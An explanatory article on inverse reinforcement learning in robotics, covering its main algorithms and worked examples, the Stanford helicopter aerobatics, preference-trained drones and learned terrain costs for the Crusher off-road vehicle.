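# Inverse reinforcement learning in robotics: what it has achieved and why moral behaviour is harder

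## How does a robot learn a reward function from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the machine is trained to make the total large. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well under it. In IRL, a person demonstrates the task, usually several times, and the computer searches for a reward function under which the demonstrations score well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, which spares the engineer from specifying them by hand.

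Researchers have used IRL, or methods close to it, on helicopters, off-road vehicles, taxi routes, cars in traffic and robot arms. IRL also appeals to people who worry about how to give machines acceptable aims. If a computer can work out what a driver wants from a record of the driving, perhaps it could work out what people value, or how they think people should behave, from a record of how they live. How much the robotics results support that hope depends on what the robots learned and how much their engineers built in beforehand, which are hard to judge without knowing how the methods work.

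### Why engineers would sooner show than specify

Good behaviour often requires trade-offs that people can make but cannot put into numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function has to specify exactly how much following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently write that function down. In practice, engineers guessed a reward, watched what the robot did, adjusted the numbers and tried again. Abbeel and Ng judged this to be a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning, based on their own work with several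 robots and conversations with engineers in industry.

The same difficulty arises in mobile robots, whose software commonly has a perception part and a planning part. The perception part measures things like slope, colour, obstacles and the density of laser returns. The planning part finds the lowest-cost path across a cost map, which assigns each patch of ground a cost to cross. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) described how engineers turned the measurements into costs with hand-designed rules, which they checked laboriously by watching the robot. The designer could usually draw the path the robot should have taken, but didn't have a set of costs that would make the planner choose it.

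### States, policies and features

Most of the literature describes the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the situations the robot can be in), a set of actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the robot reached the current state. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The MDP also has a reward function, which IRL has to learn from the demonstrations.

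A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Its value is the average discounted total reward from following it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory from someone who does the task at least adequately.

Early IRL methods do not search over every conceivable reward. They assume that the reward depends on a short list of measured quantities, called features, and that it is a weighted sum of them:

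R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether it is in the middle lane. The engineer chooses the features, and the algorithm looks for the weights.

A small example helps to compare the methods. A person steers a delivery robot from a gate to a door. Route A follows 12 m of pavement. Route B follows 4 m of pavement and then crosses 4 m of grass. The features are metres of pavement and metres of grass. The example uses a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Pavement costs 1 per metre and grass costs an unknown amount w per metre. Route A then costs 12 and route B costs 4 + 4w, so the two are equally good when w is 2. Over many trips, the person takes route A nine times in ten.

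### Copying the actions instead

The obvious alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, in which the robot learns to copy the demonstrator's actions directly. Dean Pomerleau did this in the late 1980s, when he trained a small neural network to turn coarse camera images into steering angles for a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) treats that work as the founding case of the field and uses it to explain what goes wrong with copying.

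A policy copied from demonstrations will sometimes make mistakes, and a steering mistake can move the car toward the edge of the road. A competent demonstrator rarely drove there, so the policy's next decision is more likely to be bad too. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in situations like those in its training data, and a run involves T decisions. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, we would expect about Tε per run. Because they do, the guaranteed upper limit is on the order of T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand decisions, Tε is one mistake, while T²ε allows nearly every decision to be a mistake.

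This is a real weakness, but it can also be addressed without inferring a reward. In a procedure called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the learner drives, the teacher records what he or she would have done at each moment, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. Bagnell reports that in a racing video game, plain copying failed three or four times per lap however much data it had, while DAgger, with the same number of examples from the teacher, soon came close to zero failures. Researchers also still use copying. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) list vision-language-action models, which learn a direct mapping from sensor input to actions, among the prominent current approaches.

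The better argument for learning a reward is that it can be used in new places and for new goals. A clone of the delivery robot's driver learns to turn towards the pavement nine times in ten at this particular fork. That doesn't help in another garden, where the pavement route may be three times as long. A grass cost would carry over, because a planner could add it up along any route. Ratliff and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a classifier to predict a path's next step from local features of the terrain, as a baseline for their own method. It typically got between 70 and 85 per cent of the steps right, but its paths matched the teacher's poorly.

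### The inverse problem, and the reward that fits everything

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They asked which reward functions would make a given policy optimal when the dynamics are known. Control theorists had worked on this question, which they called "inverse optimal control", since Rudolf Kalman's research of 1964. Bagnell prefers the older term because most of these methods assume the dynamics are known, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover them. Later authors often leave this assumption unstated, although having a working model of how the robot moves before learning starts is a substantial requirement.

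Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the short derivation. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it picks leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. The value of a state is a linear function of the rewards. The condition is therefore a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, one for each state and alternative action, and any reward that satisfies all of them makes the policy optimal.

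A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstrations, because it makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. In the delivery robot example, if the person had always taken route A, any grass penalty above 2 would explain the choice, and so would a penalty of zero on both surfaces. More data of the same kind would not help, because, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell therefore added a preference among the rewards that fit. They favoured rewards under which departing from the policy for a single step would lose the most total reward, and they penalised large reward values. The methods that followed can all be read as different ways of making or avoiding that choice.

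### Matching what the demonstrator accumulates

Abbeel and Ng avoided it. They observed that one can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's reward. Define the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is simply w · μ(π). Let μ_E be the demonstrator's feature expectations, which one can estimate by averaging over the recorded trajectories, and suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. The difference in value between the two is then

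|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second step requires the weights to be bounded. Abbeel and Ng assume that the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, so the length of the weight vector is also at most 1. Under that assumption, a learner that nearly matches the demonstrator's features also nearly matches the demonstrator's performance, whatever the true weights are. Without a bound, a policy could match the demonstrator on everything except an occasional collision and still perform much worse, if the weight on collisions were enormous.

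The algorithm for closing the gap runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

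Step 2 is the inverse step, in which the computer guesses at something the demonstrator wants that none of the existing policies provides. When the loop ends, the engineer has a collection of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward. A person can look through them and choose one, or the computer can pick one at random at the start of each run, with the odds set so that the average totals match the demonstrator's. The delivery robot's driver averages 11.2 m of pavement and 0.4 m of grass per trip. Neither route has those totals, but a robot that takes route A nine times in ten and the other route the rest of the time will match them on average.

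Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed depend on the number of features, not the number of states. This makes learning through a reward attractive in theory, because a road has vastly more states than there are features a driver cares about. The bounds are very loose, however. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives roughly 77,000 demonstrations.

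Their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks of which a few carried reward, the method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of trajectories. Three ways of copying the expert's actions needed many more or never came close. The method needed even fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it in advance which blocks carried reward. The test favoured the method, because the expert was a computed optimal policy and the true reward was by construction a weighted sum of the features the algorithm had.

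The second experiment used a highway simulator, in which the car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Fifteen features recorded which lane or verge the car was on and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all and preferred the right-hand lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. They reported that the algorithm qualitatively reproduced every style. It gave collisions a negative weight for the nice driver and, for the nasty driver, the largest positive weight among those the paper lists. Nothing in the method could have led it to prefer one style to the other.

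Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only performance. They note that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". The weights in their driving experiment made intuitive sense, but the guarantee does not extend to them. One can therefore use IRL successfully and still not know what the demonstrator wanted.

### Making the demonstrated path win by a margin

To choose among rewards, Ratliff and colleagues look for weights under which the demonstrated path scores higher than every other path the planner could take, with a larger margin over paths that are more wrong. A loss function measures how wrong a path is. In the simplest version, it counts the places the planner visits that the teacher did not. The margin requirement rules out the zero reward, which gives every path the same score. Among the remaining weights, the method favours small ones. It also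 allows the demonstrated path to fall short of its margin, with a penalty, in case no weights satisfy every example.

A real map has too many possible paths to compare the demonstrated one with each alternative, so the algorithm uses a planner to find the alternative that matters.

1. With the current weights, make each place on the map cheaper in proportion to its loss, so that wrong places look more attractive than they should.
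2. Plan the cheapest path on this altered map. This is the most tempting mistake available.
3. Compare its features with those of the teacher's path. Raise the cost of whatever the planner's path has too much of, and lower the cost of whatever it has too little of.
4. Repeat, with a new plan each time.

The method appealed to roboticists because step 2 can use any fast planner an engineer already has. It also takes examples from several maps with different starts and goals, and produces one set of weights that can be used on new maps.

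Ratliff and colleagues used costs to get a planner to produce the right paths, and did not claim to discover what the teacher was really optimising. They discuss IRL as related work and call their own method agnostic about whether a true reward function exists. Many later papers still classify the method as IRL, which is correct in a broad sense because it learns a cost function from demonstrations.

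The method handles inconsistent behaviour poorly. Suppose the delivery robot's two routes share their first 4 m of pavement, and let the loss be one per metre of ground that the teacher did not use. If the teacher takes route A, route B must cost at least 4 more than A, so 4 + 4w must be at least 16 and w at least 3. If the teacher takes route B on another trip, route A, with its 8 m of pavement off B's route, must cost at least 8 more than B, so w must be 0 or below. No grass cost w satisfies both. The algorithm will find a compromise, but it depends on how heavily the engineer penalises violations, and it is hard to interpret what the result shows about the teacher. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) raised this objection and noted that the problem arises quite often, whenever people behave imperfectly or the planner's map leaves out something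 they were responding to.

They also criticised feature matching. When the demonstrator is suboptimal, only a mixture of policies will match the features, and usually many different mixtures do. If there are just two routes, only one probability of taking each will match, but in a city countless mixtures will, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to choose one over another.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues kept the requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's average features and added a rule for choosing among the ways of doing so. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match, take the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that is least committed to any particular trajectory beyond what the matching requires. When each action has a certain outcome, the answer has a simple form:

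P(trajectory) = exp(reward of trajectory) / Z

Z, the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Under this model, the demonstrator usually does well but sometimes lapses, and the frequency of lapses is evidence of how much reward a lapse loses.

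For the delivery robot the calculation takes three lines. The reward of a route is minus its cost, so

P(A) / P(B) = exp(−12) / exp(−(4 + 4w)) = exp(4w − 8)

The driver takes A nine times for every time he takes B, so this ratio is 9, and therefore

4w − 8 = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which gives w ≈ 2.55

A metre of grass counts the same as about two and a half metres of pavement. If the driver had taken A 99 times in 100, the same calculation would give about 3.15. If he had taken it every time, no finite number would be large enough, and the algorithm would keep raising the weight on grass unless the engineer added a penalty on large weights.

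Real problems have too many routes to solve by hand, so the algorithm climbs towards the answer. The quantity it tries to increase is the probability of the demonstrations under the model, or rather its logarithm, and the direction of steepest increase is

gradient = (average features in the demonstrations) − (average features the model expects)

The search starts at w = 1, where grass carries the same penalty as pavement. Route B then has a much lower total penalty, so the model gives it a probability of 98 per cent, and the expected amount of grass per trip is 3.9 m. The demonstrations average only 0.4 m, so the gradient points towards a higher penalty on grass and the algorithm raises w. At w = 2 the routes are equally likely and the expected amount is 2 m, which is still too much. At w = 2.55 it is 0.4 m, the gradient is zero and the search stops. When the outcomes of actions are certain,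 the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution.

A road network has too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected features in two sweeps. The first works backward from the destination, summing the exponentiated rewards of all the ways onward from each place, which gives the probability of each turn. The second works forward from the start and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each place. Both sweeps use the dynamics. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula becomes an approximation, which holds if the randomness has little effect on how people behave. The group tested the method on the recorded routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and it predicted unseen trips somewhat better than competing methods.

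Assigning probabilities to whole trajectories, rather than separately at each decision as some earlier methods did, affects the inferred reward. Suppose three equally good roads lead to the same place, but one leaves at the first junction while the other two share a stretch and divide later. A model that assigns probabilities at each junction gives the first road half the traffic and the others a quarter each. To fit real traffic that was evenly spread, it would have to infer a preference that drivers don't have. The maximum entropy model gives each road a third of the traffic without any such preference.

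The grass cost of 2.55 is useful because the robot can apply it in new places. In a garden where the robot must choose between 20 m of pavement and 5 m of grass, the pavement costs 20 and the grass about 12.7, so the planner sends the robot over the grass, even though the driver mostly avoided it. But 2.55 doesn't directly measure how much the driver dislikes driving on grass, because it depends on the assumptions that his lapses follow the exponential rule and that pavement costs 1, a figure that did not come from the data. If pavement costs p and grass costs w, the driver's choices fix only the combination 4w − 8p, so costs of 2 for pavement and 4.55 for grass explain them equally well. The calculation also includes only two features, so it would give the same result if the driver took the short cut only on days when he was late, or stayed off the grass because of a sign.

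### Neural networks and adversaries

A weighted sum of features cannot express that grass is fine when dry and bad when wet, unless an engineer supplies "wet grass" as a feature. From the mid-2010s, researchers replaced the weighted sum with neural networks, which can learn such combinations from rawer input. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues did this within the maximum entropy framework. As before, the algorithm compares how often the demonstrator visits each place with the frequency the model predicts. It then passes the difference back through the network to adjust the reward there.

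Learning a reward function this way takes a lot of computation because every adjustment to the reward requires solving the planning problem again. According to *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, most IRL methods of the time could handle only state spaces too small to describe real driving. To address this, the researchers used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with a deep Q-network for the reinforcement learning step. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. They tested the method in a highway simulator.

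Adversarial imitation is another way to avoid the repeated planning. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot's policy receives a high reward wherever the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Training alternates small updates to the two networks, so the computer never has to solve the whole planning problem for a provisional reward. The method also works without a written model of the dynamics because it can learn from experience on the robot or in a simulator, though it may need a great deal of it.

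The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, produces a policy but no lasting reward. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrations, and its output is the same everywhere, so it gives the robot no guidance in a new place. Adversarial IRL restricts the form of the discriminator so that a reusable reward can be extracted from it, which works under further assumptions about the dynamics and about what the reward depends on. A good result from adversarial imitation therefore shows that a robot can reproduce behaviour, but not that the method has recovered the behaviour's purpose.

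### Four questions for each case

Papers describe a wide range of work as IRL, and a video of a robot doing something impressive after a human demonstration fits several quite different explanations. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the algorithm infer a reward from the demonstrations, or did it copy actions, follow a recorded trajectory or use a reward that somebody wrote?
2. Did the result run on a real machine, or only in simulation or on recorded data?
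3. What did the researchers compare it with? A hand-tuned cost function is a much harder rival than an untrained robot.
4. What did they supply by hand, in the way of features, dynamics, fixed weights, a planner or a choice among the results?

In Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, the algorithm inferred reward weights from two minutes of driving, but it ran only in a simulator. Nobody had specified a true reward against which to score the result, so the researchers compared the features of the learned driving with those of the demonstration and added their own impression of its style. They supplied the fifteen features, the simulator, the five possible actions and the fixed speed by hand. After thirty rounds, they looked through the resulting policies and picked one.

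## Did inverse reinforcement learning teach helicopters aerobatics?

The best-known success credited to IRL is a model helicopter at Stanford University. From 2006 on, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and their colleagues got it to fly flips, rolls and eventually whole airshows under computer control, with the help of recordings of a human pilot. *Technical Perspective* (2009), a commentary published alongside an article by the team in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the work as learning a reward function from an expert's behaviour, but the team's own papers give IRL a smaller role.

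The helicopter was about 1.35 m long and built for competition aerobatics. In a forward flip, it pitches forward through a full circle while staying roughly in place. When it is vertical, its rotor pushes sideways rather than up, so the helicopter falls. Once it is upside down, the rotor has to reverse its thrust to regain the lost height before the helicopter is upright again.

### Twenty-four weights, adjusted by hand

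Abbeel, Coates and colleagues reported the first autonomous low-speed flips and rolls in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), along with two kinds of "funnel", in which the helicopter flies fast circles with its nose or tail pointing at the centre. They used the pilot's flights to learn both the helicopter's dynamics and the reward. Five minutes of data were enough to learn the dynamics for the flip and roll. The pilot moved each of the four controls back and forth, keeping the helicopter upright throughout because the sensors were much less accurate upside down.

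The reward had 24 features, all squared quantities. They measured how far the helicopter was from a target trajectory in position, orientation and speed, how large the control inputs were, how abruptly they changed, and how much error had built up over time. The researchers wrote the target trajectory themselves, so the reward already specified which manoeuvre to fly. The pilot's example could only help to set the 24 weights, which determined, for instance, how many degrees of heading error counted as much as a metre of position error.

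To find the weights, the team recorded a flight by the pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm on it. The intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. Early weights may put almost no penalty on something important, and the algorithm corrects them only after the resulting policy behaves badly. In a highway simulator, this causes only a simulated collision, but a real helicopter could crash.

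The researchers therefore chose the weights by hand. They looked for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot, raised or lowered those weights, and tried again. A few rounds were enough. They described this as following "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of IRL. Feature matching and maximum entropy IRL use the same comparison, but here a person decided how to change the weights.

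The pilot's example contributed even less to the flip. The team spent about an hour setting the controller's cost matrices (its tables of weights) by hand, until the helicopter could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated when the controller flew the flips but not when the pilot did, so the team increased the penalty on changes in the control inputs. This gave them the final controller, and they reused the same matrices for the roll.

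The most impressive measurement comes from the tail-in funnel, in which the helicopter flew twelve circuits of 5 m radius at 5.3 metres per second, with a typical (root mean square) error of 1.5 m in position and 15 degrees in heading. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits at most. This is strong evidence of good control, but a computer doesn't need to infer what a person wants in order to track an engineer-specified circle more consistently than that person. One of the features that mattered, a penalty on accumulated heading error, was a standard engineering device. Without it, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees and the controllers often failed entirely.

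### Working out what the pilot meant to fly

Handwritten targets worked well for funnels but badly for flips. The target for the flip had the helicopter rotating at a fixed point in space, which no helicopter can do. One remedy was to use one of the pilot's flights as the target, and Stanford University's project page lists a video, dated June 2007, of flips learned from a single demonstration. But a pilot drifts unintentionally during a flip, and a helicopter that tracks his flight will reproduce the drift.

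Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) found a way round this in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*. A pilot who repeats a manoeuvre makes different mistakes each time, so several imperfect flights together may reveal what he was attempting. Simply averaging them does not work. The pilot reaches each stage of the manoeuvre at a slightly different time on every attempt, and the average of several possible flights may be a flight that the helicopter cannot perform. The researchers instead treated each demonstration as a distorted recording of one hidden, intended trajectory:

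recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + drift + noise

next intended state = f(current intended state) + correction + noise

Here f is a rough model of the dynamics. The correction accounts for consistent model errors across the demonstrations, and the drift term lets each flight move slowly away from the intended position. The algorithm has to estimate both the intended trajectory and the timing of each demonstration, so it alternates between the two.

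1. Start by stretching every demonstration evenly to a common length.
2. Keeping the timing fixed, estimate the intended trajectory that best fits the demonstrations and the dynamics, and how noisy each source of information is.
3. Keeping that trajectory fixed, realign each demonstration with it, using a technique from speech recognition called dynamic time warping.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

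The researchers also added the kind of advice an instructor gives a novice. They specified that flips and rolls should stay in one place and that loops should lie in a vertical plane, with a margin of error for each. The inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, although the researchers had not specified that loops should be round.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng described the complete system in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010). The system first uses 20 minutes of flight data to build a rough dynamics model for all manoeuvres. The pilot then demonstrates the new manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers keep the good attempts, usually about five. The computer uses these to infer the target trajectory and learn a more accurate dynamics model for each stage of it. The more accurate models were needed because the rough model's predictions of vertical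 acceleration were sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity.

The researchers then choose a reward that penalises departures from the target, and the computer works out a controller. In flight, the controller uses a receding horizon, which means that 20 times a second it recalculates the best controls for the next two seconds from the helicopter's actual position, taking into account an estimate of the penalties for the rest of the manoeuvre. On a calm day, the helicopter could complete an airshow without this recalculation. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, the team saw it use recalculation to complete manoeuvres that were otherwise impossible.

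### Why the exact reward stopped mattering

In 2006, the reward weights had to be chosen carefully. With inferred targets, Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of rewards worked. They thought this was probably because the helicopter could follow the new targets almost exactly.

A simplified example shows why that would help. Suppose a hand-written flip is impossible to follow exactly, and at some moment the height error and the sideways error must add up to at least 4 m. The controller minimises

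(height weight) × (height error)² + (sideways weight) × (sideways error)²

With equal weights, the helicopter does best by being 2 m off in height and 2 m off sideways. If height counts three times as much, it will be 1 m off in height and 3 m off sideways. The weights determine what the flip looks like, and a bad choice could carry the helicopter into a state where the dynamics model is wrong. But if the helicopter can fly the target exactly, both errors and the total penalty can be zero whatever the weights, provided that the controls are penalised only for differing from those the target requires. The weights still affect how the helicopter recovers from a gust, so some choices remain better than others.

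Many different weights would have produced nearly the same airshow. This was good for the engineers, but it makes the flights weak evidence of which weights the pilot would have endorsed.

### What the later flights achieved

With inferred targets, the helicopter's position during rolls varied by about 2.3 m (one standard deviation), compared with about 4.6 m under the 2006 approach. The team had repeatedly failed to write a target for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. With an inferred target, the helicopter flew it on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

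Some of the improvement came from the newer system's much better dynamics models, but the published comparison does not separate their effect from that of the targets. The typical position error in the first autonomous airshow was 3.29 m. It fell to 1.75 m after the team refined the dynamics model with data from the helicopter's own flights, which did not require changing the reward or the target.

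The team also made 25 autonomous landings with the engine disengaged, without damaging the helicopter. In this manoeuvre, called autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning during the descent. The researchers did not need to combine demonstrations for this manoeuvre. For the final flare, which slows the helicopter just above the ground, they took the pilot's best attempt and slowed it down so that it ended with no forward speed.

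### How much of this was IRL?

In 2010, Abbeel and colleagues wrote that their work had strong connections with IRL, which they described as extracting a reward function "rather than a trajectory" from demonstrations. By that definition, the main thing their system learned from the pilot was a trajectory, not a reward. Yet the same paper puts the trajectory method under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". That wording is also defensible, because a target trajectory with a penalty for leaving it assigns a number to every situation. Formally, that makes it a reward function, and most of its content came from the pilot.

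*Technical Perspective* adopts this broader reading. According to the commentary, the reward specifies both the desirable trajectories and how to penalise deviations, and the expert's behaviour implicitly contains this information. This fits the trajectories well but the penalties less well, because the researchers chose the penalties themselves and still used the manual procedure from 2006 when the weights needed adjusting.

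The delivery robot's penalty for crossing grass still applies in a new garden, but a target trajectory for a loop specifies only where the helicopter should be at each moment of that loop, so it gives no guidance for flying a different manoeuvre. For new missions, the team proposed building a library of learned manoeuvres and having a planner string them together.

The engineers did get one new manoeuvre out of old demonstrations. In "chaos", which pilots consider among the hardest manoeuvres, the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. It flew chaos after the pilot had demonstrated only flips. But the engineers did the generalising. They rewrote the control problem to ignore which way the nose pointed, kept the flipping motion of the rotor from the demonstrations, and set a spin of 320 degrees per second themselves.

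It is fair to say that the helicopter learned aerobatics from an expert and outdid him. It worked out its own control inputs from a model and a goal rather than simply copying his. But IRL in the strict sense, an algorithm that finds reward weights from demonstrations, did not make the flights possible. In 2006 it supplied a principle for tuning the weights by hand, and by 2010 choosing them had become a minor part of the problem.

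### Learning a drone's manoeuvres from comparisons

An inferred reward contributed much more to a recent project at the University of Zurich. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a small four-rotor drone to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. A person watched pairs of short simulated flights and chose the better one in each pair, and the computer inferred a reward from these choices, without any demonstration of the manoeuvre. This method addresses the same problem as IRL, though it is not IRL as the helicopter team used the term, and it suits tasks that a person can judge but not perform.

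The usual model for such choices has the same exponential form as maximum entropy IRL, with only two options:

P(flight 1 preferred) = exp(reward of 1) / (exp(reward of 1) + exp(reward of 2))

Merk and colleagues replaced it with a version that allows for uncertainty. They trained five neural networks to predict the reward at each moment, and used the spread of the predictions to measure how uncertain the reward was. When the spread is wide for two flights, the predicted preference between them moves towards even odds. During training, the drone also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the spread is wide, which encourages it to try things the person has not yet judged.

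They first tested the method with a simulated judge that always preferred the flight with the higher score under a reward they had written by hand. That reward favoured speed along a circle and penalised jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. With 1,000 such comparisons, the new method reached 88.4 per cent of the score the drone achieved when trained directly on the hand-written reward, while an existing preference method reached 55.2 per cent. These averages come from only three training runs each, and the runs varied widely. Direct training, for example, scored 432 with a standard deviation of 191. The percentages measure how well each method recovered the hand-written reward, not whether anyone liked the flying.

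The researchers then showed a human judge 1,064 pairs and got 1,000 usable answers. The whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Leaving out ties, the hand-written reward agreed with the judge on only 60.7 per cent of pairs, when guessing would give 50, even though the judge had written that reward. Abbeel and Ng had doubted that they could write down what they wanted from a driver, and the judge seems to have had the same difficulty with a drone.

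Merk and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of hand-written rewards, which do not capture smoothness, timing and overall impression well. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out other causes. There was only one judge, who as far as the paper reports did not judge the same pairs twice, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement came from inconsistent judging. The clips lasted 1.25 seconds, and the computer selected some pairs because its networks disagreed about them, so close calls were probably more common than in a random sample. The judge also saw the flights from a particular viewpoint and could not see quantities such as energy use, which an engineer might care about.

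All the versions the team trained, including the one with the hand-written reward and the one with the older preference method, then flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The flights therefore show that learning from comparisons can work outside a simulator, but not that the new method is better than the alternatives. The team also trained a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons, with no hand-written reward for the manoeuvre and no change to the settings, and the real drone flew that too. For the powerloop trained on human comparisons, the person who judged them also chose which saved version of the policy to fly.

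## How well has it worked for crossing terrain and planning routes?

The Stanford helicopter team needed an accurate model of flight before any reward could be useful. A ground vehicle that only has to choose a path is an easier case for IRL. Its dynamics are simple, because a vehicle that heads for the next patch of ground usually reaches it, and existing planners can find the path across a map with the lowest total penalty. Engineers still need to know what penalty to assign to each patch of ground or stretch of road, and a demonstrated path is direct evidence of this.

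The costs matter most on rough ground. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) explain in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* that where there is only clear ground and solid obstacles, a wide range of cost functions will send a robot along nearly the same path. Once there are bushes and tall grass, the best path depends on how much worse a bush is than grass. Somebody also has to decide how far the vehicle should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

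### Planning, comparing and adjusting

Silver and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used LEARCH (short for "learning to search") on Crusher, a vehicle for autonomous cross-country driving. LEARCH extends maximum margin planning to costs that need not be a weighted sum of features. Both methods repeatedly plan a path, compare it with the demonstrated one and adjust the costs. LEARCH makes the adjustment differently, by first marking the cost as too low for the kinds of ground that the planner used more than the demonstrator did, and too high for the kinds it used less. It then fits a simple function that predicts these marks from the features, and uses that function to change the costs.

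The cost function works from features, so a correction also applies to similar ground that neither path touched. Unlike LEARCH, some earlier systems labelled the ground a person drove over as good and the ground beside it as bad. A driver may cross an unpleasant ditch because the alternatives are worse. In that case, LEARCH lowers the cost of the ditch only until the demonstrated path has the lowest total cost.

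Human demonstrations caused problems when they were longer than necessary. Suppose a driver wanders across a uniform meadow and covers 12 m where 10 m would do. The planner takes the straight line, so the demonstration contains more meadow than the plan, and the algorithm lowers the cost of meadow. The straight line is still the lowest-cost path, because no positive cost per metre can favour the longer one. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering the cost, which undoes what it learned from other demonstrations. Silver and colleagues fixed this by giving the two paths equal total weight. Meadow then counts as 12/12 in the demonstration and 10/10 in the plan, so its cost doesn't change.

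They also let the computer shift each demonstrated path within a narrow corridor before comparing it with the plan. In one example, the demonstrated paths ran slightly too close to some trees, and this adjustment tripled the average cost the algorithm gave to trees. Finally, they discarded moments that fitted badly with the rest of a drive, such as when a driver headed into a dead end he had not yet seen. These repairs depend on the engineers' assumptions about how people go wrong.

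### Crusher and the hand-tuned alternatives

Crusher used two cost maps, one made from satellite or aerial data before the drive and one it built from its cameras and laser scanners as it drove. Learning clearly improved the overhead map, but for the onboard map, hand-tuned costs did about as well as learned ones.

To make an overhead map by hand, engineers trained a classifier to sort the imagery into terrain types, then set a cost for each type. At a site of about 60 square kilometres, Silver and colleagues compared this map and the learned one with paths drawn by a team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs. The average mismatch was 23 per cent lower with the learned map. At a smaller site, drawing example paths for the learned map took 12 minutes, while classification and tuning for the engineered map took an hour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mismatch was 0.43 for the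 learned map and 0.56 for the engineered one. A map learned from the classifier's output alone scored 0.52. Most of the improvement at this site therefore came from image details that the classification had discarded, and less from better costs for each terrain type.

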